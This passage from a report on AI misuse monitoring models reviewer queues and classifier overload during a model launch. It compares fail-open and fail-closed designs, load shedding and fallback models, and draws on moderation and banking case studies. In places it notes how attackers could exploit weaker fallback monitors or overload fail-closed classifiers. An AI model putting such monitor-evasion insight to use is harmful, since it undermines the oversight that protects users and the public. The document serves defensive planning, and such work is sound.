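The same formulas apply to the review team that receives 200 cases an hour. With 40 reviewers always on duty and each case taking ten minutes, the team can complete 240 cases an hour. The offered load is 33.3 reviewers and utilisation is 83%. Erlang C gives a 19% chance that a new case has to wait and an average wait of about 17 seconds across all cases. The simpler approximation behind the square-root rule gives an average wait of about 15 seconds.

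This apparently comfortable margin depends on reviewers working on cases for the whole shift. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook simulated its human moderation queues and notes that productive hours often fall short of scheduled hours. If the 40 reviewers spend 80% of their time on cases, they complete only 192 an hour, and the team would be saturated before the launch.

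Cases that return for another review have a similar effect. If one case in ten comes back after each review, 200 new cases an hour become about 222 reviews an hour. If one in six comes back, the team must complete 240 reviews an hour and has no spare capacity. A company should therefore base its capacity figure on measured completions, and count a case as complete only if it stays closed.

In one of Facebook's simulated examples, moving an extra queue of cases to a team in Texas raised the team's utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. About 3% more work increased the average time from arrival to decision sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. The example comes from social-media moderation, but a team that reviews AI misuse could see the same effect near full capacity.

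### Example B: the same team during the launch

Now 600 cases arrive every hour for 48 hours, while the team still completes 240. Utilisation is 250%, so Erlang C has no steady state to describe. The backlog can still be worked out by subtraction, since it grows by 360 cases every hour:

(600 − 240) × 48 = 17,280 cases

A case that arrives at the end of the surge has 17,280 others ahead of it. The team reviews 240 cases an hour, so the case waits 72 hours. Arrivals then return to 200 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by only 40 cases an hour. Clearing it takes 432 hours, or 18 days, which means the two-day surge delays reviews for 20 days in total.

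If cases can wait up to 46 hours in the queue, as in the earlier 72-hour example, new cases start to miss that limit about 31 hours into the surge. This continues for about a week, and around 41,600 cases wait too long. If the team worked strictly in order of arrival, it would start missing a one-hour limit for suspected live cyberattacks after 40 minutes.

The calculation also gives the staffing requirement. If a surge lasts D hours, λ cases arrive per hour and the longest acceptable wait is M hours, the team must complete this many cases an hour:

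λD / (D + M)

To keep the wait under 24 hours, the team must complete 600 × 48 / 72 = 400 cases an hour. If each reviewer completes six cases an hour, the team needs 67 reviewers on duty. The next table shows the effect of different staffing levels, assuming the extra reviewers stay until the backlog is gone.

| Reviewers on duty | Cases completed per hour | Peak backlog | Longest wait | Time to clear after the surge |
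|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 240 | 17,280 | 72 hours | 18 days |
| 52 | 312 | 13,824 | 44 hours | 5 days |
| 67 | 402 | 9,504 | 24 hours | 2 days |
| 98 | 588 | 576 | 59 minutes | 1.5 hours |

Adding 12 reviewers to the original 40 cuts the time needed to clear the backlog from 18 days to five, because the team's spare capacity after the surge rises from 40 cases an hour to 112. A company that cannot find 67 reviewers can still clear the backlog much faster with a smaller increase, though it would still have to find those reviewers at short notice.

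The calculation treats cases as a smooth flow and ignores random variation. This variation makes little difference to a backlog of thousands, but it matters in the last row, where a few unlucky hours could push the wait past an hour. Liu and Whitt analyse a fuller version of this method, known as a fluid model, for services such as call centres and hospitals. Their version includes changing arrival rates and staff levels, and customers who leave before they are served. Suspicious cases stay in the queue until they are reviewed, so the simpler calculation fits misuse review well, unless the team closes some cases unread.

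The same arithmetic applies to an offline monitor. Suppose it can process 20% more than ordinary traffic, and traffic doubles for 48 hours. At the end of the 48 hours, the monitor has a backlog equal to about 38 hours of ordinary traffic, and a new record waits 32 hours, which exceeds a 24-hour limit for users exempt from real-time blocking. Once traffic returns to normal, the monitor needs eight more days to catch up.

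A backlog may also reduce the quality of review. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers decide how long to spend on each AI-generated draft by weighing the risk of an error against the delay to the rest of the queue. In one numerical example, when risky drafts became more common, the risk at which a draft was worth checking rose from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers skipped more drafts. This result is theoretical and concerns checking AI's work rather than detecting misuse. If misuse reviewers respond in the same way, they may keep up their speed during a surge by missing more harmful cases.

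### Why long-run averages mislead

A steady-state formula can also understate the wait if the company enters the wrong average. Over a 30-day month that includes the two-day surge, an average of 227 cases arrive per hour. The 40 reviewers can complete 240 an hour, so their average utilisation is 94%, and Erlang C gives an average wait of about three minutes. In the backlog calculation, the 115,200 cases that arrive before the queue clears wait 36 hours on average.

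The formula fails here because it applies only when the arrival rate is constant. Demand is far above capacity for one period of the month and slightly below it for a long period. Spare capacity late in the month cannot speed up reviews that were due in the first week. A capacity forecast should therefore go hour by hour and carry unfinished work forward.

Steady-state formulas are still useful for smaller, predictable changes in demand. Green, Kolesar and Whitt (2006) show how to adapt them for services with a regular daily pattern of demand. These formulas suit a monitoring team's ordinary week, when demand varies but stays below capacity. When a launch pushes arrivals above capacity for hours or days, the company should calculate the backlog directly.

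Simulation can include details that neither approach captures. Facebook built its simulator because arrival rates changed over time, there were not always enough reviewers, and a post's harm depended on how many people would see it. The simulator replays past cases together with reviewers' schedules and skills, and it can add a one-off surge, such as 200 hours of extra work, to a chosen queue. An AI company could add a surge the size of Example B's backlog, 2,880 hours of work, to its own records and see which group of reviewers would run out of time first, even if the team as a whole seemed large enough.

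## Choosing what happens when automated monitors are overloaded

A launch can bring more traffic than forecast, so a company needs to decide in advance what happens to requests that its automated monitors cannot check in time. Otherwise the outcome depends on how an engineer happened to write the error handling. Code that logs a classifier timeout and continues processing the request fails open, while code that turns every classifier error into a refusal fails closed. According to *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, almost no team can say which its own system does.

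Suppose a company's real-time classifiers can complete 10,000 checks a second, and a launch brings 15,000 requests a second. The company can handle the excess in eight main ways, which it can combine.

| Option | Who bears the cost | What remains undetected | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Possible victims of misuse | Misuse in the unchecked requests | The possible harm is minor or reversible |
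| Fail closed | Users who get a refusal | Nothing extra | A single missed request could do serious harm |
| Queue the answer | All users, who wait longer | Nothing extra | Bursts of a few seconds, and batch jobs |
| Check later | Possible victims, until the check | Misuse that succeeds before the check | The misuse takes days or weeks |
| Check a sample | Possible victims | Misuse outside the sample | The company wants to measure misuse, not block it |
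| Use a cheaper monitor | Possible victims, and users it wrongly blocks | Misuse that only the stronger monitor would catch | The company has already tested the cheaper monitor |
| Refuse low-priority traffic | Users whose work has low priority | Nothing extra | Much of the traffic can wait |
| Serve a weaker model | Users, who get worse answers | Misuse that the weaker model can still help with | The weaker model cannot give dangerous help |

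### Letting some requests go unchecked

If the system fails open, at least a third of requests go unchecked. The share can be much larger if the classifiers process requests in order of arrival, because nearly every verdict may then come after the timeout. To keep coverage at two-thirds, the system has to stop sending the classifiers requests they cannot check in time.

The system can limit the damage by sending the answer but saving the exchange for the classifiers to check after the peak. A two-hour peak would leave 36 million exchanges to check. If traffic then fell to 8,000 requests a second, the classifiers would have 2,000 checks a second to spare and would catch up in five hours. That is fast enough to stop someone who needs weeks of help, but too slow to stop an attack like the three-hour cloud takeover described earlier.

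The same choice arises within a single answer when a service displays text while the model is still writing. Amazon's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Bedrock, its cloud service for running AI models. In the default synchronous mode, Bedrock holds back each piece of text until its filter has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, it sends the text immediately, scans it in the background and blocks the rest if it finds a problem. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and an overloaded filter runs ten seconds behind, the user receives about 500 tokens before the filter can stop the answer.

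A company could also check a random two-thirds of requests. This gives no better coverage than failing open, but it gives a fair estimate of how much misuse is getting through. Failing open doesn't, because the requests that time out cluster in the busiest minutes and so aren't a random sample. Sampling is a weak way to block misuse, however, because someone who sends the same prohibited question five times has an 87% chance that at least one copy goes unchecked, unless the company suspends the account after catching another copy.

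### Keeping a check on every request

Holding each answer until a classifier is free ensures that every answer is checked, but it works only for short bursts. In the example, 300,000 requests are waiting after one minute, and a new request waits 30 seconds. After an hour, the wait is 30 minutes, which is acceptable for an overnight batch job but too long for a chat.

A lighter monitor can check requests that the full classifier has no capacity for. Suppose it needs a tenth of the compute and catches 80% of misuse, while the full classifier catches 95%. The fleet could then give about 9,400 requests a second the full check and the remaining 5,600 the lighter one. Together they would catch about 89% of misuse, compared with 63% if the excess requests went unchecked. This assumes that misuse is spread evenly across requests and that attackers cannot choose which check they get.

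Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* explains that Google Search uses a similar method: under high load, it prioritises results from higher-ranked pages and may sacrifice some accuracy. But people searching the web rarely try to exploit a less accurate result, whereas an attacker who works out when the fallback monitor is running can save the most dangerous questions for those hours. The company therefore needs to red-team the fallback monitor before the launch and use its lower recall in the safety case.

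Failing closed would refuse 5,000 requests a second, nearly all of them from legitimate users. It would also give attackers a way to disrupt the service. The tianpan.co post cites research in which strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, wrongly flag more than 97% of the requests that contained them. Those strings caused false alarms rather than timeouts, but an attacker could similarly block other people's requests by overloading a classifier that fails closed.

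### What Microsoft, Google and Amazon document

Microsoft chose to fail open for the content filter in Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. Microsoft's documentation page *Content filtering* described this behaviour in 2024, and its *Content filtering overview* still did in April 2026. The application receives the ordinary success code, HTTP 200, and an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for that object. The object is in a field called `content_filter_result` in the 2024 example and `content_filter_results` in the 2026 example, so code that checks only one name could miss the warning.

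The warning goes to the application that sent the request. That helps a developer who wants to prevent misuse, but a developer who is misusing the model learns which answers went unfiltered. Microsoft also monitors for abuse separately, so it may still detect the misuse later. The main filter covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and what happens when it fails does not show how AI companies configure their classifiers for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

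Google's screening service, Model Armor, behaves differently across products. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* covers developers who call Gemini models directly. If Model Armor is unreachable, returns an error or is not available in the region, the platform skips the screening and continues with the request. Google warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. The exception is an exhausted quota, which the integration still reports as an error in the mode that inspects and blocks traffic.

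In Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for businesses, the customer's administrator chooses between the two failure modes. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*, the assistant defaults to fail closed if the administrator configures it through the API without choosing a mode. Google does not count blocked queries as violations of its service agreement in either mode, so the customer bears the consequences of a refusal.

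When a customer's application calls Amazon's filter separately from the model, the customer decides what the application does if the filter is overloaded. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* lists the errors an application receives if it exceeds its quota or the filter is unavailable. A successful call returns the number of characters checked and the total number, so the application can measure how much of the text was checked. In June 2026, Amazon added an interface for checking individual steps of an agent's work. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) explains that the interface returns scores and the developer decides whether to block, pass, retry or log.

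Software that connects applications to these filters can have opposite defaults. A gateway from MuleSoft waits five seconds for Amazon's filter and then refuses the request, unless the customer has turned on an option to fail open. Mend's *Error handling* describes a guardrail library that, by default, lets a request continue when a check crashes. A company using such software needs to test what the software does when a check fails.

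Default quotas can cause an outage during a launch surge even when the provider has plenty of chips. Google allows 1,200 Model Armor calls a minute per project by default and advises customers to request 20–30% more than their expected peak, according to Google Cloud. In Google's example, 500 users a minute need 1,000 calls, one for each prompt and one for each response, so a quota of 1,200 to 1,300 is a reasonable starting point. Doubling that traffic at launch would require 2,000 calls a minute. Amazon's new interface allows 1,500 calls a minute by default in each region, or 25 a second. AWS's *Quotas* warns that Amazon may reject sudden bursts even when total traffic is below the limit.

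### Refusing traffic before the expensive work starts

Load shedding means deliberately refusing or dropping some work so that the system can do the rest properly. *Handling Overload*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, recommends that servers reject requests quickly when a customer has exhausted its quota. This assumes that sending an error takes far fewer resources than doing the work. Google notes an exception for simple memory lookups, which take almost as many resources to refuse as to answer. With a large language model, refusing takes far less computation than answering, provided the system refuses before the model starts to write.

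A typical request passes through a gateway, an input classifier, the model and an output classifier. If the system refuses a request because the output classifier is overloaded, the model has already used chip time and the user has waited for nothing. It is better for the gateway to admit only as many requests as the slowest later stage can handle. To do that, it needs current figures for both spare monitoring capacity and the model's load. An agent may need hundreds of checks for one task, so the gateway should reserve capacity for tasks already under way before it admits new ones.

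The gateway also needs to use little computing power when deciding which requests to refuse. Netflix's engineers, in a post republished by Frontend Feeds (2024), described a filter that reads a request's priority from a short header and can refuse the request without reading the rest. An AI company should not let the sender set the priority, because an attacker would choose the highest one. It could assign the priority from the account's record instead.

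Google's internal software gives each request one of four criticality levels: CRITICAL_PLUS, CRITICAL, SHEDDABLE_PLUS and SHEDDABLE. An overloaded server refuses the least critical requests first, and those it accepts carry their label to later services, which apply the same priority. handbook-hld's *Graceful Degradation* summarises this scheme and contrasts it with AWS, which decides what to refuse as close to the user as possible. For misuse monitoring, refusing requests early saves more compute, but later stages still need the label. Without it, the offline monitor might discard the record of a high-risk request to make room for a harmless one.

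Criticality describes how much users need an answer, not how much harm the answer could do. A vetted laboratory that is exempt from some blocks may be both an important customer and one whose records a company most needs to check. The company should therefore use two labels, one to decide which requests to refuse and another to decide how thoroughly to check the rest.

Shedding also depends on a sensible timeout. AWS's Builders' Library article *Using load shedding to avoid overload* describes a team that built shared software for Amazon's services and found it hard to choose a default timeout, because the software had no information about how long each call would normally take. Misuse monitoring has the same difficulty. A timeout that suits a short chat message would cut off the check of an hour-long agent transcript, so the company needs a separate timeout for each kind of work.

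### Why an overload can outlast the surge

Users and applications often resend a request that fails, and these retries can keep monitors overloaded after traffic has returned to normal. Bronson and co-authors named this pattern "metastable failure" in 2021. A temporary trigger, such as a traffic surge, pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there.

Suppose traffic falls back to 8,000 requests a second after the launch peak, but the queue is still so long that every check finishes after its caller has timed out, too late to be useful. If each caller tries three times, the fleet receives 24,000 checks a second but can complete only 10,000. The queue keeps growing even though the classifiers are working at full speed. It would shrink only if new requests fell below about 3,300 a second, far fewer than the fleet normally handles with ease.

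When several parts of a system retry failed requests, the retries multiply. If the user's application tries three times and the gateway calls the classifier three times for each attempt, one request can produce nine checks. cspinetta explains in *Autoscaling Won't Save You from Overload* that failing servers make the problem worse, because their work moves to the remaining servers, which may then fail too.

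Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, had a similar problem in November 2025. It fixed the main cause of a large outage at 14:30, but ten minutes later, retries and a backlog of login attempts began to overwhelm the dashboard where customers manage their sites (Cloudflare, 2025). Customers had trouble logging in until about 15:30, when engineers increased the dashboard's capacity.

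Several changes can break the loop. The classifiers can discard checks whose callers have already given up. The gateway can limit retries to one for every ten requests, which in the example would reduce the load to 8,800 checks a second and let the queue drain. AWS advises customers to use exponential backoff with jitter, which means waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay so that callers do not all retry at once. Some customers may not follow that advice, so a company also needs to enforce limits at its own gateway.

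Failing closed adds more load from retries than failing open, because users who are refused have a reason to resend their requests and users who get an answer usually don't. A company that chooses to fail closed should therefore put retry limits in place first.

### Reliability practice and security standards

The November outage began in Cloudflare's bot detection, which scores how likely each request is to come from an automated program. A database change doubled the size of a file the detection software read, and the file exceeded a fixed limit. On the newer version of Cloudflare's network software, the detection module crashed and visitors saw error pages. On the older version, traffic kept flowing, but every request got a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have blocked many real visitors too.

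A second outage, on 5 December, lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. While rolling out protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability, Cloudflare had turned off an internal testing tool, which exposed an old programming error. Afterwards, Cloudflare (2025) promised that if a configuration file was corrupt, its systems would return to a known good state or "pass traffic without scoring, rather than dropping requests". It added that some services would probably let customers choose to fail open or closed. In *Code Orange* (2025), the company said it should not have dropped traffic by default during the November crash.

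By May 2026 Cloudflare had finished this work and adopted a more detailed rule. Its systems first try to return to the last configuration that worked, which the company calls failing stale. If they can't, they fail open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare chose to fail open for bot detection. An AI company could likewise return to its previous classifier after a faulty update, but this would not help in a surge, because the old classifier needs chips too.

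An organisation can comply with a basic US security control for audit logging, the recording of who did what on a system, while its system keeps running with gaps in the log. The control, AU-5 in the SP 800-53 catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires organisations to alert staff when logging fails and to take further actions that they choose themselves. The examples in STIG Viewer's *Response to Audit Logging Process Failures* include shutting the system down, overwriting the oldest records and no longer generating new ones.

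Open Security Architecture gives the wording of two stricter, optional additions to AU-5. Under AU-5(3), organisations set traffic limits "reflecting limits on audit log storage capacity" and reject or delay network traffic above them. AU-5(4) requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a degraded mode when logging fails in ways the organisation has specified, unless it has another way to log. Neither is in any of NIST's baselines, its standard sets of controls for systems at different risk levels (CSF Tools, *AU-5*). An earlier version of the guidance, reproduced by STIG Viewer, also stressed keeping an organisation's essential work running.

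These additions concern log storage, so they apply most directly to the pipeline that carries records to the offline monitor. If that pipeline can store 12,000 exchanges a second, a company following AU-5(3) would reject or delay traffic above that rate instead of losing records. Applying the same rule when a real-time classifier can't keep up is reasonable, but NIST does not require it.

Cloudflare and NIST protect against different losses. When bot detection fails open, some unwanted programs reach a website, while failing closed can make the site unavailable to everyone. When an audit log fails, investigators may permanently lose the evidence of an attack. Misuse monitoring includes both kinds of case. Missing an insult is a small loss, like letting a bot through, but a single unchecked answer about a biological weapon could do far more harm than refusing a request.

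### Falling back to a weaker model

A company can avoid some of this conflict by sending some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's safeguards did this when it released Claude Fable 5. A company could use the same mechanism as a degraded mode, a planned reduction in service or monitoring during overload. In the example, the strong model would answer the 10,000 requests a second that the classifiers can check, and the weaker model would answer the other 5,000.

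Routing requests to a weaker model relieves the overloaded classifiers only if that model cannot give dangerous help and so can run without them. The gateway also has to choose which requests to route without using the classifiers' output. It could decide by account type, the tools a request uses or the remaining capacity, all of which it can look up with little computation.

When the company switches to a weaker model, users get a worse answer but not a refusal, so they have less reason to retry. The main drawbacks are the lower quality and the spare chips needed to keep the weaker model ready for a sudden increase in traffic. Long agent tasks are particularly difficult, because a weaker model taking over halfway through might damage the stronger model's work. For those tasks, the company could pause the agent or let it finish under full monitoring, and use the weaker model only for new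 requests. It should also tell users about the switch so they can decide whether to wait.

### An example policy by risk level

A company can sort unchecked requests by the harm they could lead to, given the model, the tools and the user's permissions, since it doesn't know how harmful they actually are until the monitor checks them. The illustrative policy below starts at 90% utilisation because delay gives little warning of overload in a large pool of classifiers.

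| Risk level | At 90% utilisation | If the monitor still cannot keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Low: a model that cannot give dangerous help | Use the cheaper monitor | Fail open, save every exchange and check it within 7 days |
| Medium: a model that could help with fraud but not with mass harm | Use the cheaper monitor and postpone batch jobs | Hold answers for up to 10 seconds, then refuse |
| High: a model that could help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks | Refuse low-priority traffic and keep the full monitor for the rest | Switch new requests to a weaker model, or refuse them if it is full |
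| Vetted users exempt from real-time blocking | Check their records first in the offline monitor | Limit their traffic to what the offline monitor can check within 24 hours |

Apart from the exemptions vetted users already have, only the low-risk row allows a request to be answered without any prior check. Even then, the system should count each missed check and raise an alert, so that staff notice if failing open becomes routine. If the overload lasts for days, limits on new users could reduce the load further.

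The company also needs a rule for returning to normal. It could wait until utilisation has stayed below 70% for an hour, then readmit traffic in steps of 10%, checking the queue after each step. If it restored full service as soon as utilisation fell below 90%, waiting users could return all at once and overload the monitors again.

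## Planning human review for a surge

The review team in the earlier example has 40 people on duty and needs 67 to keep its longest wait under 24 hours. Keeping 27 more people on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts requires 81 more reviewers. Before the launch, the company therefore has to arrange extra reviewers and decide which cases will wait if it is still short of them.

### Why reviewers take longer to add than servers

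A company must recruit, vet and train new reviewers before they can close cases. Vetting matters because reviewers read private conversations. Some cases also require rare expertise, such as the ability to tell a student's biology question from a step toward a weapon. If judging a case depends on classified information, the reviewer needs a government security clearance, which can take months to get.

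Reviewers also make decisions with serious consequences. In June 2025, OpenAI flagged and banned an account for violating its usage policies but did not refer the user to the police. Eight months later, Canadian police alleged that the user had killed eight people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The hard part was deciding whether to call the police, which OpenAI later said involved "complex, challenging decisions". The case is not evidence of a backlog, because OpenAI had found the account. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the company as saying that "a small team" reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others. A company can't safely double the size of such a team for one busy week.

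Overtime adds less review capacity than it would in most office jobs, because people who review disturbing material need breaks and rotation. An OpenAI job posting for a safety analyst in Dublin, for example, warned of content that may be sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing.

Hurrying reviewers is risky too. Compliance Services Group describes a bank whose analysts each reviewed an average of 100 money-laundering alerts a day, or about one every five minutes in an eight-hour day. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, determined that the bank had wilfully failed to report suspicious activity. The bank had also cut the number of alerts its analysts reviewed, so the case doesn't show how many errors came from haste.

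### Getting more from the people available

An on-call reserve consists of employees from other teams who have already trained as reviewers and who judge a few real cases each month to stay in practice. In the example, the company would need its 81 reservists for about four days, two for the surge and two to clear the backlog. They should come from teams with no launch duties, so that the company doesn't need the same people for the launch and for review.

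Contractors can supply larger numbers of reviewers. They are suited to common types of case, such as fraud, which frees the company's own experts for the rest. The contract should guarantee a specific number of trained reviewers by a fixed date. Otherwise, the contractor may start recruiting only when the surge begins.

Merging duplicate cases can help as much as hiring. Suppose a jailbreak spreads on a forum and 40% of the 600 cases an hour are copies of a prompt that reviewers have already judged. If software applies the same decision to the copies, 360 cases an hour remain, and the original 40 reviewers can keep the longest wait to 24 hours. The software should merge cases only when the prompts match and list every account on the merged case, because one of the people using the prompt may be far more dangerous than the others.

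The company can also restrict an account or its content automatically until a person decides. In 2024, when its classifiers identified an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI removed the image until a moderator had reviewed it. For biology questions, Redwood Research suggests two thresholds. People might audit the most suspicious 0.2% of queries, while the system refuses the most suspicious 2% or sends them to a weaker model.

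The two-day surge produces 28,800 cases. If each concerns a different account and nine in ten are harmless, pausing every account would lock out 25,920 innocent people, some of them for three days. The company could instead pause only the accounts in the most urgent tenth of cases and disable the relevant tool for the others.

### Ordering cases by severity

If the team reviews cases in order of arrival, an urgent case that arrives at the end of the surge waits 72 hours. Suppose instead that classifiers sort the 600 hourly cases into 60 urgent, 120 serious and 420 routine ones, and reviewers always take the most severe case next. Under the usual queueing assumptions, an urgent case then waits about 20 seconds on average and a serious one about 80 seconds, even though the team is far over capacity.

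The entire shortage of reviewer time falls on routine cases. The team can review only 60 of them an hour, or one in seven, and the other 360 join a backlog that still reaches 17,280. If the team reviewed all cases in order of arrival, a routine case from the first hour of the surge would wait at most an hour and a half. If reviewers take the highest-scoring routine cases first, a low-scoring one from that hour could wait 20 days. They might never review it if enough new users stay after the launch to raise ordinary arrivals from 200 cases an hour to 240, because the team would then have no spare time to reduce the backlog.

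This is acceptable only if the low-ranked cases really are less dangerous. If the classifiers rank cases as routine and one in a thousand of those is actually serious, about 20 serious cases will be misjudged during the surge. The company could set aside a tenth of its reviews, or 1,152 over the two days, for a random sample of routine cases. The sample would have about a two-thirds chance of including at least one of the 20. It could reveal that the ranking is wrong, but most of the misjudged cases would still go unread.

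If cases move up the list as they age, reviewers eventually reach each one. But this adds no capacity, so old cases that aren't urgent should still rank below urgent ones.

### The Christchurch video

In March 2019, an attacker livestreamed on Facebook as he shot worshippers at a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Other people uploaded copies to many sites, often altered to evade matching software. YouTube told Vice that related videos arrived "at times as fast as a new upload every second".

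YouTube's software normally flagged a video and a person decided whether to remove it. After the New Zealand shooting, executives bypassed the moderators and let software that could detect the most violent footage remove videos immediately, according to a Washington Post interview with Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, which The Independent also published as *New Zealand shooting*. They also disabled the tool for searching recent uploads. The software deleted many harmless videos, which Mohan called a "trade-off", and publishers could appeal.

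A shortage of moderators probably doesn't fully explain this decision. If a moderator needs a minute to judge a copy, 60 moderators can handle one upload a second, and Google had announced plans for up to 10,000. False alarms would have added work, but even a fully staffed team would have left each video online until someone watched it.

Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) reports that the company blocked 1.2 million copies of the attack video at upload in the first 24 hours and removed about 300,000 more after users had posted them. Rosen, a Facebook vice president, says copies got through because the matching software struggled to recognise more than 800 visually distinct variants.

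Facebook's priority rules also failed. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook sped up its review of reports about recently ended broadcasts only if they concerned suicide. This user had chosen a different reason, so the report went through the ordinary procedure. An AI company could make the same mistake if its fast queue accepted suspected cyberattacks but not threats of violence.

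A popular jailbreak could spread in a similar way, with many people altering one prompt. An AI company could decide in advance which patterns software may act on without a reviewer and which features to switch off. But banning a user does not take back an answer the user has already received, whereas removing a video prevents further views. YouTube's moderators also knew which footage to look for, but misuse of a new model may be unfamiliar.

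### YouTube without most of its reviewers

The Covid-19 pandemic tested the same system in 2020 by reducing the number of reviewers rather than increasing the number of cases. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says the company could have flagged only as much as its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept decisions accurate but left more harmful videos online. Instead, it let software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some would be harmless. The table combines YouTube's reinstatement rates with removal totals from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and appeal counts from MyJoyOnline.

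| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that led to reinstatement | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated (calculated) | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |

YouTube accepted lower accuracy when removing suspected violent extremism and content potentially harmful to children, so removals in those areas more than tripled. To limit the damage from mistakes, it generally issued strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, only after a person had reviewed the video. It also assigned extra resources to appeals.

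The reinstatements amount to 1.4% of removals, but that is a minimum error rate, since uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. If the uploaders who didn't appeal had equally good grounds, half of removals were mistakes. The true rate was probably in between, because people with good grounds are more likely to appeal.

An AI company that replaces reviewers with software during a surge should therefore expect more appeals and set aside people to handle them. The 50% reinstatement rate is a poor forecast for 2026, because current language models can judge context far better than YouTube's 2020 classifiers could. The figures also don't show how much harmful content the software missed.

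### U.S. Bank's alert cap

U.S. Bank took the option that YouTube rejected when it set its money-laundering detection software to produce a fixed number of alerts a month. From at least 2009, it capped the six largest of the software's 22 sources of alerts. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the caps allowed the bank to employ fewer investigators. It had between 25 and 30 for much of the period, and still had 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. In 2009, the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme warned that the staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and projected a 47% increase in alerts.

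The bank knew what it was missing because it regularly investigated a sample of the alerts just below the cap. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report, the formal notice banks send to the government. The bank stopped the testing in April 2012 and kept the caps. A later review, mostly of six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, found that suppressing alerts had kept the bank from reporting more than $318 million in suspicious activity. The bank filed 1,528 reports late as a result.

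Another rule shows how removing duplicate alerts can go wrong. Once the software had produced an alert for an account, it produced no more for that account for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A limited check of three types of alert found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

In February 2018, FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty for the alert caps and other violations. The bank paid $70 million of it to the Treasury, and its payments in a related Justice Department case covered the rest. FinCEN later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

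An AI company could do the same thing by raising the score at which its classifiers escalate a case. In the launch example, a higher threshold could cut escalations from 600 an hour to 240. Reviewers would then meet every deadline, but 360 suspicious exchanges an hour would never become cases. Testing exchanges that score just below the threshold, as U.S. Bank did with its alerts until 2012, takes little work and helps measure how many suspicious ones are missed. The bank's 50% figure applies only to alerts near the cap, so it doesn't mean that half of all the alerts it ignored were suspicious.

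U.S. Bank was also understaffed for years, while a launch surge lasts days, and the bank had a legal duty to monitor transactions that has no general equivalent for AI misuse. AI companies may still face a similar financial temptation to understaff monitoring, because enforcing their rules means losing customers as well as paying salaries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules provided an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

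### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans for each half-year. Anthropic (2025) covers the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) covers the second half, and Anthropic (2026) covers the first half of 2026.

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
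| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3% | 3% | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in half a year, to about 63,000 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1,750 people working six productive hours a day, so software probably makes most of these decisions. Reviewing the appeals, about 2,200 a day, would take about 61 people at the same pace. The share of bans overturned also rose, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that more people with good grounds appealed. The totals include people banned for using Claude from unsupported regions, so they don't measure dangerous misuse.

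Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse material, which takes much less judgement than assessing an unfamiliar case. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the center for the same period. OpenAI has explained that several reports can concern the same user or file, so the number of separate cases may be lower.

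Neither company includes reviewer numbers, backlog size or overall time to action in these figures. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) promises only to review user reports "as quickly as possible". The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test in which the center's researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl and reported harmful content through OpenAI's EU reporting system. The lack of replies could equally reflect a backlog, a routing error or a decision not to answer.

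OpenAI publishes median times to act on notices from the EU. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the figure for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory received. If nine subcategories each had one notice handled in an hour, and a tenth had 10,000 notices with a median of 100 hours, the published median for the category would be one hour. These times also cover notices from outside the company, not cases that its own monitors escalate.

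According to Pinsent Masons, the EU classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules that come with it.

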